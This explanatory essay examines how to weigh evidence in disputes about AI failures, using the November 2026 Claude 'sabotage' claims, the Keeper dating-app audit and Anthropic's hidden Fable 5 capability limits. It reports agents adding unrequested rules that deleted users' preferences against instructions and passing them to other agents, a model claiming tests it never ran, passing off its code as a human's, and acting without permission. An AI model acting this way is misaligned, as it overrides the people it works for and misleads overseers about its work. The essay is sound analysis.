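# Standards of evidence in disputes about AI failures

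## What a report of an AI failure claims

People who use AI systems sometimes report that a system lied to them, deleted their data, ignored their instructions or got worse over the past month. The provider, the company that runs the system and sells access to it (such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic), often disagrees. Some disputes end with an admission or a retraction. Many stay open, partly because each side holds records that the other cannot see, and partly because they are often arguing about different things. For example, a user may show that a file vanished, and the company may answer that it never designed the product to delete files, when both statements can be true.

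The reporter is whoever claims that a failure happened. This is usually a user, but researchers, journalists and providers also report failures. Judging what a reporter has shown takes some knowledge of how AI products work, because different parts of a product can cause the same bad result.

### Model, system and harness

A model is a trained neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is to follow. Almost everyone uses a model as part of a system, which also includes instructions, tools, memory and software. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the text that the model receives, runs the tools that the model's output calls for and carries out actions such as editing a file. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages, and the user often can't see it. O'Reilly's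 *Whistle-Blowing Models* describes the system prompt of Claude 4, an older Anthropic model, as the length of a book chapter, and questions whether anyone can write such a document without conflicting instructions.

An agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, where each action depends on the results of the last. A coding agent reads a company's code, changes it, runs tests and writes messages about what it did. It can also start helper agents, which get narrower jobs and may see only part of the history. An agent's mistakes tend to do more damage than a chatbot's, because the software running the agent acts on them.

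The difference between model and system matters when a user complains about an answer, because the model the user names may not have written it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the company's two most capable products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that sort requests and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version (a system card is the document in which a provider describes a model's tests and limits) warned that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless requests too. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026),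 the older model Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests.

Professional testers face the same ambiguity. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the newer system card on a biology exercise in which teams of experts worked with the model. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular product surfaces and tool use, not necessarily to the model's abilities.

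### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Software that runs a model does not usually pick the most likely fragment every time. It draws at random, in proportion to the probabilities. If the model assigns each candidate fragment *i* a score $z_i$, the chance of drawing it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the provider or the user chooses. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the top candidates and a high one spreads them out. Suppose that at some point in a coding task the model gives 97% to text that keeps a feature and 3% to text that removes it. A hundred runs from that point would remove the feature about three times.

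Small differences accumulate over long tasks. If two runs had a 99% chance of agreeing at each of fifty choices, they would agree at all fifty only about 60% of the time, and after the first disagreement they would be working on different text. The input also varies more than users often think. The model receives the whole conversation, along with any files and memories the harness adds, so two people who type the same last sentence have rarely sent the same prompt. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*, an article about complaints in 2024, also lists temporary shortages of computing power and occasional processing errors as causes of variation. The Decoder's staff found that even reliable prompts sometimes gave poor results, and that asking again usually fixed them.

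It follows that one person's bad answer and another person's good answer to the same prompt do not contradict each other.

### Who can see what

The user has the transcript (a complete or partial record of what the user and the system wrote to each other) and can see the effects in their own files. Coding harnesses often also keep a session log, which automatically records tool calls, files touched and times. The user normally cannot see the full system prompt, whether a hidden safeguard acted on the request, whether the provider changed something that week, or how other customers fared with the same task.

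The provider can see much of this, but it doesn't know what a manager asked for in a chat channel, who reviewed the code, or what the user had hoped to get. Outsiders have whatever the provider and the user publish, plus whatever they learn by testing the product as it is at the time.

The provider's knowledge is also incomplete, so it can truthfully say that it knows of no fault in a model that has one. When OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o in 2024, it could not list specifically how the model's answers had changed. According to The Decoder, the company explained that research methods for measuring and describing such changes in detail did not exist yet.

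### Four claims in one complaint

A complaint about an AI system can contain up to four separate claims, and ordinary language runs them together.

- An occurrence claim: the behaviour happened at least once.
- A frequency claim: the behaviour happens at a certain rate, or more often than before.
- A causal claim: a particular thing (the model, the harness, the instructions, the user) produced the failure.
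- An intent claim: the provider or the model meant the outcome.

If a coding agent deletes a folder, a session log with the delete command and the time is good evidence that this happened, but it doesn't show how often it happens. Calculating a rate also requires counting the sessions in which the agent could have deleted something and did not. In a product with a million sessions a day, even a fault that occurs in one session in ten thousand will give a hundred people a day a genuine log of it. If one of them posts a log and it spreads, the others will check theirs, and reports will surge even though the rate has not changed.

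Knowing the failure rate would not establish the cause. The model may have produced the wrong command, the harness may have passed it the wrong path, the system prompt may have included an instruction to clean up, or the user may have asked for the deletion an hour earlier and forgotten. Distinguishing these causes requires changing one while holding the others fixed. Even proof that the model caused the deletion would not show that anyone intended to remove the folder. Evidence of a provider's intent includes internal documents, training objectives or deliberately installed restrictions. It is much harder to say what would count as evidence of a model's intent. One candidate is behaviour that keeps working toward the same result when circumstances change, for instance if the model tries another method after being corrected.

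In 2025, users complained for weeks that Claude had become worse at writing code, and some suspected that Anthropic was throttling it to save money or computing power. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints*, the company then said it had fixed two bugs affecting two of its models and was still investigating a third model. Anthropic denied ever degrading quality on purpose. The users were right that something had got worse, but these facts didn't support the cause and motive that some of them had named.

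Evidence for one claim can still be relevant to the others. Ten failures that all favour the provider's interests are better evidence of a motive than ten with no such pattern. But each step from one claim to the next needs its own argument. Someone who uses a word like "sabotage" skips those arguments by asserting an event, a culprit and a purpose at once.

### The sabotage dispute of November 2026

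The word "sabotage" was at the centre of a dispute in the last week of November 2026. For several days developers had been posting on X that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning work. The broadest charge came from Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who also has a contract with Anthropic, according to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude models used for AI research will "try to sabotage the work at every stage". He said that when he confronted Claude, it called its actions a mistake and explained nothing further. He had also built a skill (a reusable add-on for an agent) called "DoNotSabotage", which sends the work to OpenAI's Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Neon instead.

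Schirano's sentence makes all four claims. As quoted, it gives no session, task or date, so nobody can check the claims. The add-on shows that he believes the charge enough to act on it. Claude's admission adds little evidence if Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, is right that chatbots nearly always apologise when questioned, even for correct choices.

Astropulse, the pixel artist behind the Retro Diffusion image models, made a more specific report on Thanksgiving night. He posted two grids of sprites (small game images). One came from an image model that Claude had helped him build, and its sprites were still broken after 24,000 training steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the network). The other came from a model built with Neon, and its sprites were clean by 4,000 steps. Astropulse said that Claude had built something different from what it had described to him, ignored explicit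 instructions, slowed the training runs and given the model too few high-resolution examples. His tests had passed throughout, and he had seen nothing like this on an earlier, smaller model. The fullest account of his test and what followed is on the website Freedom Bunker.

The grids are evidence that one training project went badly, but they are poor evidence for the four things he said Claude did. Each of those is a separate occurrence claim that someone could check against the code and session logs. A mislabelled dataset or an unsuitable network design would produce the same ugly sprites. The passing tests are consistent with sabotage, but also with ordinary machine-learning bugs, many of which never raise an error message.

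Edwin Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, also objected that the test was not side by side, because the Neon session had started on top of Claude's work. If so, the grids compare a first attempt with a revision, and revisions usually look better whoever makes them. The comparison then doesn't support the causal claim that Neon would have done better given the same empty folder. But if Neon got clean sprites by changing what Claude had written, something in Claude's work did need changing. Arbus asked for session IDs, which a provider can use to look up its own records of a session, and Astropulse answered on Saturday 28 November that he was collecting a packet of material.

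#### The Keeper audit

The most detailed evidence came from Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the AI matchmaking company Keeper. On 27 November he wrote that he had asked Neon to audit Keeper's code for subtle sabotage by Anthropic's models. He said Neon had found that Claude silently added rules to ignore users' stated skin-tone preferences, and that it "intentionally sabotaged" a second model, which estimates IQ. When asked how he had framed the request, he replied that he had simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. That instruction suggests a conclusion in advance, so Neon's verdict deserves little weight. The particular lines of code it pointed to are more useful evidence, because people can read them for themselves.

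Hours later Kozloski posted a timeline and four redacted exhibits. One of his engineers had pulled the entries from Claude's work logs, Slack messages and the code history, and Neon had summarised them. Freedom Bunker's account begins on 15 October, when an engineer told Claude to test every preference about looks that members list, including skin tone. On 20 October Keeper's machine-learning lead said to keep all of them unless one hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. About an hour later a helper agent that Claude was using classed ethnicity as a "protected trait" and left it out by default. About thirty minutes later, a second helper extended the rule to skin tone.

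On 22 October, a Slack update that Claude had shortened for the company's leadership still listed ethnicity as excluded but no longer mentioned skin tone. The same day, Claude told the engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later, a review agent recommended leaving the decision to a human, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences. Claude then reported that it had fixed "two real problems". On 19 November, Claude drafted a message assuring the lead that the model included all the preferences. Eleven minutes later, it recorded a problem in a note: one in seven of the members it had sampled no longer had any preference about looks that the system could use. The next day, a different agent adopted the rule for a new task.

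The exhibits are stronger evidence than the timeline because they are closer to the original records. One is a commit (a saved change in the code's history) that was live in Keeper's product, names skin tone as a protected field and lists the model Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author. Another is a unit test, a small program that checks one piece of code. In its example, a member cares a great deal about a partner's fair skin and blue eyes, and the system discards the eye colour along with the skin tone. For the occurrence claim about the dropped preferences, this is about as good as published evidence gets short of the full files. Kozloski also offered, as the Indian newspaper Mint reports, to share his screen live with independent researchers who wanted to verify the claims. That could let them see the unredacted instructions and messages, which bear on occurrence and on cause, but it could not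 show them anything about other customers or Anthropic's aims.

The most widely repeated figure comes from Keeper's own evaluation. *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 6.5% of members who had described the looks they want lost those preferences. In nearly a quarter of those cases, or about 1.5% of all members who had described a look, the rule removed other traits too. These figures measure how far one rule reached inside one product. They don't measure how often Claude writes such rules, and Keeper's only evidence on that is a single chain of events in a single codebase. The 6.5% is also less than half the one in seven (about 14%) given in Claude's note of 19 November. The note's sample may have included people whose preferences were unusable for other reasons, but Freedom Bunker gives both numbers without reconciling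 them.

Other developers' counts from that week need the same care. A developer called Wappy had Neon review forty days of work by Claude models, and it labeled 142 of 413 commits "security theater". His prompt had told Neon to find where Opus had added unnecessary guardrails, so the 34% measures how often Neon applied that label under that prompt. Youssof Al Toukhi, who makes mobile games, said Claude had written 58 unwanted policies into his game, but a screenshot from his own audit shows about 40 of them attributed to AI agents and the rest to teammates or unbuilt defaults.

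#### Who caused it, and did anyone mean it

The Keeper timeline mostly supports Kozloski on the cause. The instruction was to keep the preferences, and the rule against them first appears in the output of Claude's helpers. Critics replied that Keeper's engineers had ignored a request for permission, and pointed to the words "unless you say yes" in the logs. Kozloski says that this line concerned another question and that Claude's stated default was to keep members' written preferences, a dispute that only the full logs can settle.

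The word "silently" is less well supported. Crémieux, one of two people whom Kozloski invited to check the logs, pointed out that on 22 October Claude had told the engineer that "the fix drops those preferences", and that the summary sent with the code for review mentioned the drop in one line. Nobody caught it. Kozloski answered that no human reads every line at a company that ships about a million lines a week, that only an automated bot had done so, and that nobody had requested the rule. These points are compatible, since Claude's agents introduced the rule and a review process without human readers let it through to the product. The record also contains both a disclosure of the change and, elsewhere, assurances that no such change had happened, so neither side's short version fully describes it.

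Kozloski reads the contradiction as a lie, saying Claude told people that every preference was live when it "knew the opposite was true". His own timeline makes this hard to establish, because on 19 November the assurance came eleven minutes before the discovery about the one in seven. The deletion dated from October, so the information existed somewhere in the logs, but that doesn't show it was in the text Claude was working from on 19 November. Helper agents that see different parts of a history can contradict each other without any of them having a plan. The rule also looks like a crude, overly broad filter, which counts somewhat against a purely ideological purpose. It discarded eye colours that happened to share a sentence with skin tone, and it discarded mentions of freckles, which Keeper's model does not track. But an agent chose the term "protected trait", which comes from discrimination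 law, so some moral or legal rationale does seem to have shaped the rule.

Kozloski used his strongest language in his accusation about the IQ model, for which he had published the least evidence. Mint noted that he had not released the logs behind it, and Faisal's report of 29 November described the evidence as still being assembled. Until that evidence appears, the accusation claims intent behind an event that has not been publicly established.

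### What Anthropic conceded and what it denied

Arbus replied on X late on Friday 27 November. He denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work but acknowledged that Claude sometimes makes mistakes. He attributed some of the reports to what the company calls "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself" during long tasks. He advised users to ask Claude to review and remove such rules, and said that Anthropic was working to reduce the behaviour in future models.

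Anthropic's response concedes more of the four claims than headlines about a denial would suggest. It conceded occurrence in general terms. Arbus said that the behaviour appears in several models, including Opus 5.5, and, according to Soha, that the company also sees it in its own internal work. He thereby accepted that things of that kind happen, without confirming Keeper's timeline. On frequency, he said only "sometimes". On cause, he and Kozloski both attribute the problem to the model's behaviour, and they describe nearly the same mechanism, in which one agent passes on to the next a rule that nobody asked for. They disagree about what to call it, and that disagreement is entirely about intent, which Anthropic denied outright. Overcaution explains why a rule persisted, but it does not obviously explain the messages in Keeper's complaint that said the rule was not there.

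In his reply to Schirano, Arbus also denied a possible cause. He said Anthropic does not lower the quality of Claude's answers on AI research while the model is running, except for two days in June 2026, when its newly released model Fable 5 had hidden limits. Fortune (2026) reported that the limits drew protests and then an apology. Arbus offered Schirano a call, and Schirano said he would accept.

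Anthropic also acknowledges that it used training to limit some of Fable 5.2's abilities that could speed up AI development, which complicates its denial of intent. Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, which follows a report by TechCrunch, reports the company's position that the changes do not affect ordinary programming and that limiting an ability is different from covertly damaging a project. According to thezvi, METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, had examined an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. This is consistent with Anthropic's admission.

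Anthropic's distinction is sound as a statement about purpose, because limiting what a model can do is different from making it sabotage someone's work. But users can only see the difference if the limited model declines the task or says that its result is poor. If it writes a plausible training script that does not work, the user loses the same days whether the cause was a limit or sabotage. "I feel like this is worse than saying no," one person wrote under Astropulse's post. Anthropic's documents contain at least one relevant figure. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, reports from the system card that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. That is a high rate, and it comes from the provider itself. But giving up early is different from writing a bad rule into somebody's code, and the percentage alone does not show whether the deliberate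 limits caused the model to give up.

The trained limits cannot explain what happened at Keeper. The commit names Opus 5.5, which Arbus lists among the models without those training changes, and the rule dates from October, before Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The limits could have caused Astropulse's trouble if he was using Fable 5.2, since he was building an image model, but the coverage refers only to "Claude". Another possible cause is that Anthropic's safeguards redirected his requests. Requests they flag as frontier AI development now go to a different model, with a visible notice, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that harmless machine-learning work can trigger this. Anthropic should be able to use his session IDs to establish which model answered him and whether a safeguard redirected his requests.

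They would settle it for one user. Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur who posts as Beff Jezos, instead asked Arbus for third-party benchmarks or audits showing that Claude does not sabotage machine-learning research. That fits Schirano's allegation better, because a charge about what Claude does "at every stage" is a claim about a rate, and sessions chosen by the people angriest about them cannot establish or refute it, however many there are.

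## How much weight the reporter's word carries

People who judge a dispute about an AI failure usually start with the reporter's account. The logs come later, if at all, and most readers of a complaint never open them. The account is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the reporter would be to give it if the failure had happened, compared with if it hadn't.

### Testimony as odds

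Probability theory gives the comparison an exact form. Write *H* for the claim that the failure happened and *R* for the report of it. Then

$$\frac{P(H\mid R)}{P(\text{not }H\mid R)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(R\mid H)}{P(R\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The left side is the odds that the claim is true after the report. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the report. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, and if it equals 1, the report doesn't change the odds.

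A common complaint is that a coding agent acted without permission, and the provider's own figures give a rough prior for how often this happens. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes an automated pre-release review of 40,000 sessions in its coding product, Claude Code. The model's tone turned negative in about 1.4% of them, and in roughly a third of those the cause was that it had acted without the user's permission. That comes to about one session in 200. The true rate is probably higher, since the model will not have sounded unhappy every time it acted without permission.

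Suppose a product handles ten million sessions a day and its agent oversteps in one of every 200, or 50,000 sessions. If one affected user in a hundred complains in public, that makes 500 true reports. Suppose also that in one session in a million, a user sincerely misreads what happened, perhaps because they forgot they had approved the action, and complains. That makes ten false reports. The likelihood ratio is 0.01 divided by 0.000001, or 10,000. The odds that any given complaint is true are 500 to 10, so a reader who believes such complaints will be right 98% of the time.

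If users were just as honest and careful as before but were reporting something that really happens in one session in a billion, the ratio would still be 10,000. True reports would arrive about once every 27 years, while false ones would still arrive at ten a day. The odds would be 100,000 to 1 against any given report being true.

Readers also see the reports that spread, not a random sample of users' experiences. With ten false reports expected daily, the chance of a day without one is about 1 in 22,000, so a sincere, alarming and mistaken report would be available almost every day even if the product never had the fault. The existence of a report is therefore almost no evidence that the fault exists. The number of reports would be evidence, and so would any feature of this report that mistaken ones tend to lack. Selection can make even a common complaint less reliable. A mistaken story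 can be as dramatic as the misunderstanding behind it, and if false reports were fifty times as likely to go viral as true ones, the 50-to-1 odds that the complaint is true would fall to even.

### What moves the ratio

A reporter whose last five bug reports held up has shown a low rate of false reports, at least for that kind of bug. That record is a poor guide to their accuracy on other kinds of claims. For example, a security researcher who has reported many confirmed software flaws usually has no comparable record of confirmed claims about what a model intended.

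Technical competence mostly lowers the chance of a false report. Someone who doesn't know that a harness may shorten a long conversation to fit the model's context window can easily conclude that the AI defied an instruction when the instruction had been cut. But noticing that a folder is missing takes no expertise, so a novice's word on that is worth about as much as an engineer's.

Access matters because people often report things they could not have observed. A user who has lost a folder can see that it's gone. If the user adds that the provider ordered the deletion, that claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because an angry person would be about as likely to suspect this whether or not it was true.

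An interest in the outcome makes a report weaker evidence because it makes a false report more likely. Competitors have such an interest, as do people seeking refunds or followers. But this discount is easy to overdo. A user who lost a week's work wants compensation because something happened, and that interest counts against the report only to the extent that the user would have made it even if nothing had happened. For the same reason, statements against the reporter's interest count for more. Pietro Schirano accused Claude of sabotage in November 2026 while holding a contract with Anthropic, which is a reason to think he meant it but only a weak reason to think he had read the situation correctly.

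A report also deserves more weight if the reporter would lose something were it false, but not were it true. A named engineer who gives dates and file names can be caught out, while an anonymous reporter loses nothing by being wrong. Anonymous employees of a provider need different treatment, because they mainly fear being punished for a true report.

### Hume's argument and Coady's reply

The best-known argument for disbelieving a sincere witness is in David Hume's essay "Of Miracles", a section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748).

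1. A sensible person believes things in proportion to the evidence.
2. Testimony is evidence only because experience has taught us that reports usually match the facts.
3. When a reported event goes against experience, that experience counts against the report, and the hearer has to weigh the two.
4. A miracle would break a law of nature, and uniform experience supports the laws of nature, so the evidence against a miracle is as strong as evidence from experience can be.
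5. Testimony could therefore establish a miracle only if the falsehood of the testimony would be more miraculous than the event.

A report makes an event more likely than not only if the report's likelihood ratio is larger than the prior odds against the event. Hume added that people enjoy surprise and wonder, and so retell marvels more eagerly than they should.

The fourth premise doesn't carry over to most AI failures. Nobody has uniform experience of coding agents obeying instructions, and providers themselves publish cases of agents disobeying them. A support desk that answers "our model does not do that" is drawing Hume's conclusion without the uniform experience his argument requires. Hume's own example of an Indian prince who refused to believe reports of frost is a closer match. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly from what he knew, but the prince was wrong because all his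 experience came from a warm climate. People who know a product well from its previous model are in a similar position whenever a new one comes out.

Hume's friend Richard Price objected in 1767 that we believe improbable reports all the time. When a newspaper prints a winning lottery number, we rightly believe it despite the enormous odds against that number, because a misprint would also have been very unlikely to produce it. The same reasoning applies when a user says that an agent renamed forty files after rivers. Although that would be strange behavior for an agent, it would also be a strange thing to report by mistake.

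In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady challenged the second premise. Hume says that experience shows reports to be reliable, but Coady objected that no single person has checked more than a tiny fraction of what they have been told. If "experience" means everyone's combined experience, each of us knows about it through testimony, so the justification is circular. Coady also argued that a community whose reports had no general connection with the facts could not have a working language, because no one could learn what its reports meant. He concluded that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, like perception and memory, and that a hearer may start from trust and look for reasons to withdraw it.

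This matters in practice because most people who report AI failures have no track record. On a strict reading of Hume, a first-time reporter hasn't yet earned any trust, while on Coady's view a hearer should accept the report until someone finds a specific reason to doubt it. Coady seems right about plain observation, but his argument is about testimony as a whole, so some kinds of testimony could still be poor. A user who explains *why* the agent failed is drawing an inference, and a hearer can trust what the user saw and still ask to see the reasoning. The odds formula doesn't settle the disagreement, because it needs a value for the ratio and the two philosophers differ over where a hearer may get one.

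### Too little belief and too much

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker defines testimonial injustice as giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of a prejudice about the kind of person they are. Her main example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whose true account the white jury will not believe. The jury insults him as someone who knows things, and everyone who relies on the verdict loses the benefit of what he knew.

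Fricker's definition requires prejudice, so an honest misjudgment is not an injustice in her sense, and neither is giving someone's word less weight to match a real difference in competence. A support engineer can reasonably doubt a hobbyist's theory of why a training run failed. But poor English in the hobbyist's message is not a good reason to doubt their statement that a file existed on Tuesday. Fricker had identities such as race, gender and class in mind, and lacking a job title is not quite one of them. However, job titles and fluent English are common stand-ins for those identities, and neither is much evidence of whether someone can tell that a file is gone.

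Fame causes the opposite error, too much credibility. Fricker did not regard excess credibility as a typical case of testimonial injustice, partly because she thought hearers do not have a limited amount of credibility to divide among speakers. The philosopher José Medina replied that people judge credibility by comparison, so believing one party too readily can amount to disbelieving whoever contradicts them. Medina's view fits AI disputes better, because attention is limited and a provider's staff can answer only a few complaints in public. Fame mainly brings a report more readers. It raises the report's likelihood ratio only when the reporter became famous for being right about similar things. Fricker advises hearers who suspect themselves of prejudice to adjust their judgment upward. With a well-known founder, it makes sense to adjust downward and to ask whether the same post would persuade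 anyone if it came from a week-old account.

### When many reports count as one

If reports are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Ten independent reports with a weak ratio of 3 each give a combined ratio of 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, which would overcome almost any reasonable doubt. If nine of the ten people merely repeated the tenth, and would have done so whether or not the claim was true, the combined ratio stays at 3.

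Reports count as independent here if a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. Accurate reports of the same fault naturally resemble each other, so resemblance alone is not a sign of copying. Copying makes shared mistakes more likely, but so does a confusing message that every reporter sees, or a habit of asking the same rival model to look for sabotage, as several developers did in November.

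Many cases fall in between. The pixel artist Astropulse wrote that he was sceptical of the posts about sabotaged machine-learning research, so he tested Claude on his own work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026). His observation that his own training run went badly is new evidence. But the earlier posts had told him what to look for and what to call it, so his diagnosis adds much less than an independent one would have.

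### The provider is a reporter too

A provider's denial of a fault is also testimony, and the same questions apply to it. The provider has far better access than any user, but it also has more at stake, and its record may be mixed. For example, Anthropic acknowledged engineering missteps in Claude Code in April 2026 after first implying that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*.

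The weight of a denial therefore depends on what it denies. After a viral post on X claimed that Claude's maker had banned a user and reported them to the authorities, the company said the message was not real, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic: Viral Claude “Banned and reported to authorities” message isn’t real*. This denial is good testimony because a company knows what messages its product displays, and any other recipient could expose a false denial by posting the message they received. "We see no evidence of a decline" is weaker testimony because it may only mean that nobody has looked in the right place.

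Providers also report their own failures, and readers tend to believe these admissions because they seem to go against the provider's interest. The Fable 5 card contains several. In one, Claude said it had tested a piece of work from end to end when it had not. In another, it tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. These admissions are probably true, but they also serve Anthropic's interest. Anthropic presents them as evidence that the model can't yet replace its researchers, which supports its finding that the model stays below one of the company's risk thresholds.

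Critics sometimes object to a report only because it serves the reporter's interests. When Anthropic reported that an AI system had carried out a large cyberattack with almost no human oversight, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten legislators into rules that would hurt open models. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* notes that a US senator had just called for tougher regulation in response to the findings. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta had released open models. Both interests are reasons to want better evidence about the attack, but they don't show whether it happened as described.

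### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

The episode that most affects how people now hear Anthropic's denials began on 9 June 2026, when the company released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), listed three areas where classifiers would screen requests: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). The older Opus 4.8 would handle any request the classifiers flagged, and Anthropic promised to tell users every time this happened.

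The post left out a fourth area, which appeared only in the 319-page system card. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* and credited Jonathon Ready with highlighting it. The passage covered requests aimed at frontier LLM development (work on the most advanced large language models), such as building pipelines for training data or designing specialised chips. Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness on these requests, with no visible sign to the user and no switch to another model. The methods included altering the prompt, steering vectors (numbers added to the network's internal activity to shift its output) and retraining that adjusts only a small set of weights. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

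It gave two reasons. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service also already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, a rule that the least scrupulous developers were most likely to ignore.

If 0.03% of traffic meant 0.03% of sessions, the imaginary product with ten million sessions a day would weaken 3,000 of them. Hardly any of those users could have reported it, because a deliberately weak answer looks like any other weak answer. For a hidden limit, *P*(*R* | *H*) is close to zero, so the absence of complaints would have been almost no evidence against one. Critics learned of this limit by reading Anthropic's card. A reader on the forum Hacker News quoted the paragraph 52 minutes after someone posted the card there.

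The backlash came within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the limits "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who wrote of "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, also objected, as did safety experts who usually side with the company. Several of these people had an interest, since they do research that the limits might have hindered. That hardly mattered, because anyone could open the card and check, and readers didn't need to know who Ready was either. None of the critics Goldman quotes describes receiving a weakened answer. They objected to the policy, and the evidence for it was Anthropic's own statement.

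Anthropic backed down almost at once, telling Wired that it would make the safeguards visible and apologising for having made "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a fuller explanation from the company. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it for gaps, and that building one takes time. Hiding the safeguards had let it ship the model quickly, since a hidden safeguard can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. From that week, flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice. A spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false alarms as a result.

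On 11 June Anthropic revised the card, adding a changelog that explains what changed and why, but removing the original paragraph. Its wording survives because others had quoted it, among them Willison and Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. In the revised card, Anthropic still describes the first version as a "runtime modification of Claude’s capabilities" and discloses that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures. Of the version it launched, it says only that the model showed no more apparent distress with the limits than without them, and doesn't say how much worse the answers got.

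Journalists changed the story as they retold it. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, citing Wired, says researchers found that Fable 5 quietly rerouted their requests to a lesser model, although the original system card had ruled out rerouting. By November, *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos*, in the Uruguayan newspaper El Observador, was describing an error that had degraded answers and that the company quickly corrected, so a deliberate policy had become something like a bug. Anyone who counted these articles as separate confirmations would have counted one paragraph of a system card several times, twice in altered form.

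### What the episode does to later denials

Before June 2026, anyone who claimed that Anthropic was secretly weakening Claude's answers in some field had no precedent to point to. Willison believed that the company had never before announced silent interventions of this kind. Now there is a precedent, and it shows that Anthropic had the technique and was willing to use it on paying customers. The motive also remains, since the revised card repeats the concern about accelerating other developers. The launch post's promise to inform users was true of the three areas it named, but most readers would have thought that they would always be told. Any later denial should therefore be read as covering only what it explicitly states.

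In Anthropic's defence, it documented the limits. A company set on concealment would have left that paragraph out, and might well have escaped notice because the limits affected so little traffic. If Anthropic tends to document such things, a later system card that mentions no hidden limit is some evidence that there isn't one. The company also dropped the policy quickly. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the hidden limits a serious mistake that Anthropic fixed within 48 hours, and considers the restriction on frontier work legitimate in itself.

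One weakness in that defence is that outsiders mostly learn of hidden limits when providers disclose them. They would therefore see a record in which every known limit was disclosed, whether or not there were others. The better argument is that hiding a limit entirely would require many employees to keep quiet, and a leak would do far more damage than the paragraph did. But the backlash also taught every provider that being open about such limits is damaging. Some will have decided not to impose them, while others may have decided to impose them without saying so.

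On balance, the episode should raise the prior, but not by much. Suppose a reader put the chance that a new Anthropic model carries an undisclosed limit on AI research at 1% before June and 5% after it. A blanket denial should lower that estimate only slightly, because a company with something to hide would probably issue one too. If a guilty company would do so 80% of the time and an innocent one always would, the 5% falls only to 4%. A detailed denial is riskier to fake. If it gives dates, names the June exception and covers matters that hundreds of employees could contradict, a guilty company might issue it only 20% of the time, and the estimate returns to about 1%. This reasoning applies to limits on frontier AI work. The June policy hardly raises the chance that Anthropic would tamper with a dating app's code, because the policy was never aimed at that kind of work.

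## What screenshots, shared transcripts and logs can prove

A reader who doesn't want to rely on a reporter's word can ask to see the record. Records of AI failures differ in how much of the event they capture and in who could have altered them, and a record can be strong in one respect and weak in the other. The table lists six common kinds, starting with the one that captures the least.

| Record | What it can establish | Who could alter it | What it often leaves out |
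|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The words in one window | Anyone with a web browser | Earlier messages, date, settings |
| Share link | The words of a reply or a conversation, as the provider stored them | The provider; the user chooses what the link covers | Custom instructions, memory, some files and tool data, model version |
| Exported conversation | The whole conversation, sometimes with the user's settings | The user, with a text editor | The provider's system prompt, hidden safeguards |
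| Code history | Each saved version of the code, in order | Whoever controls the code, until someone else has a copy | The instructions behind a change, and work that nobody saved |
| Session log | Prompts, tool calls, results and times | Whoever controls the computer | System prompt, safeguards, other sessions |
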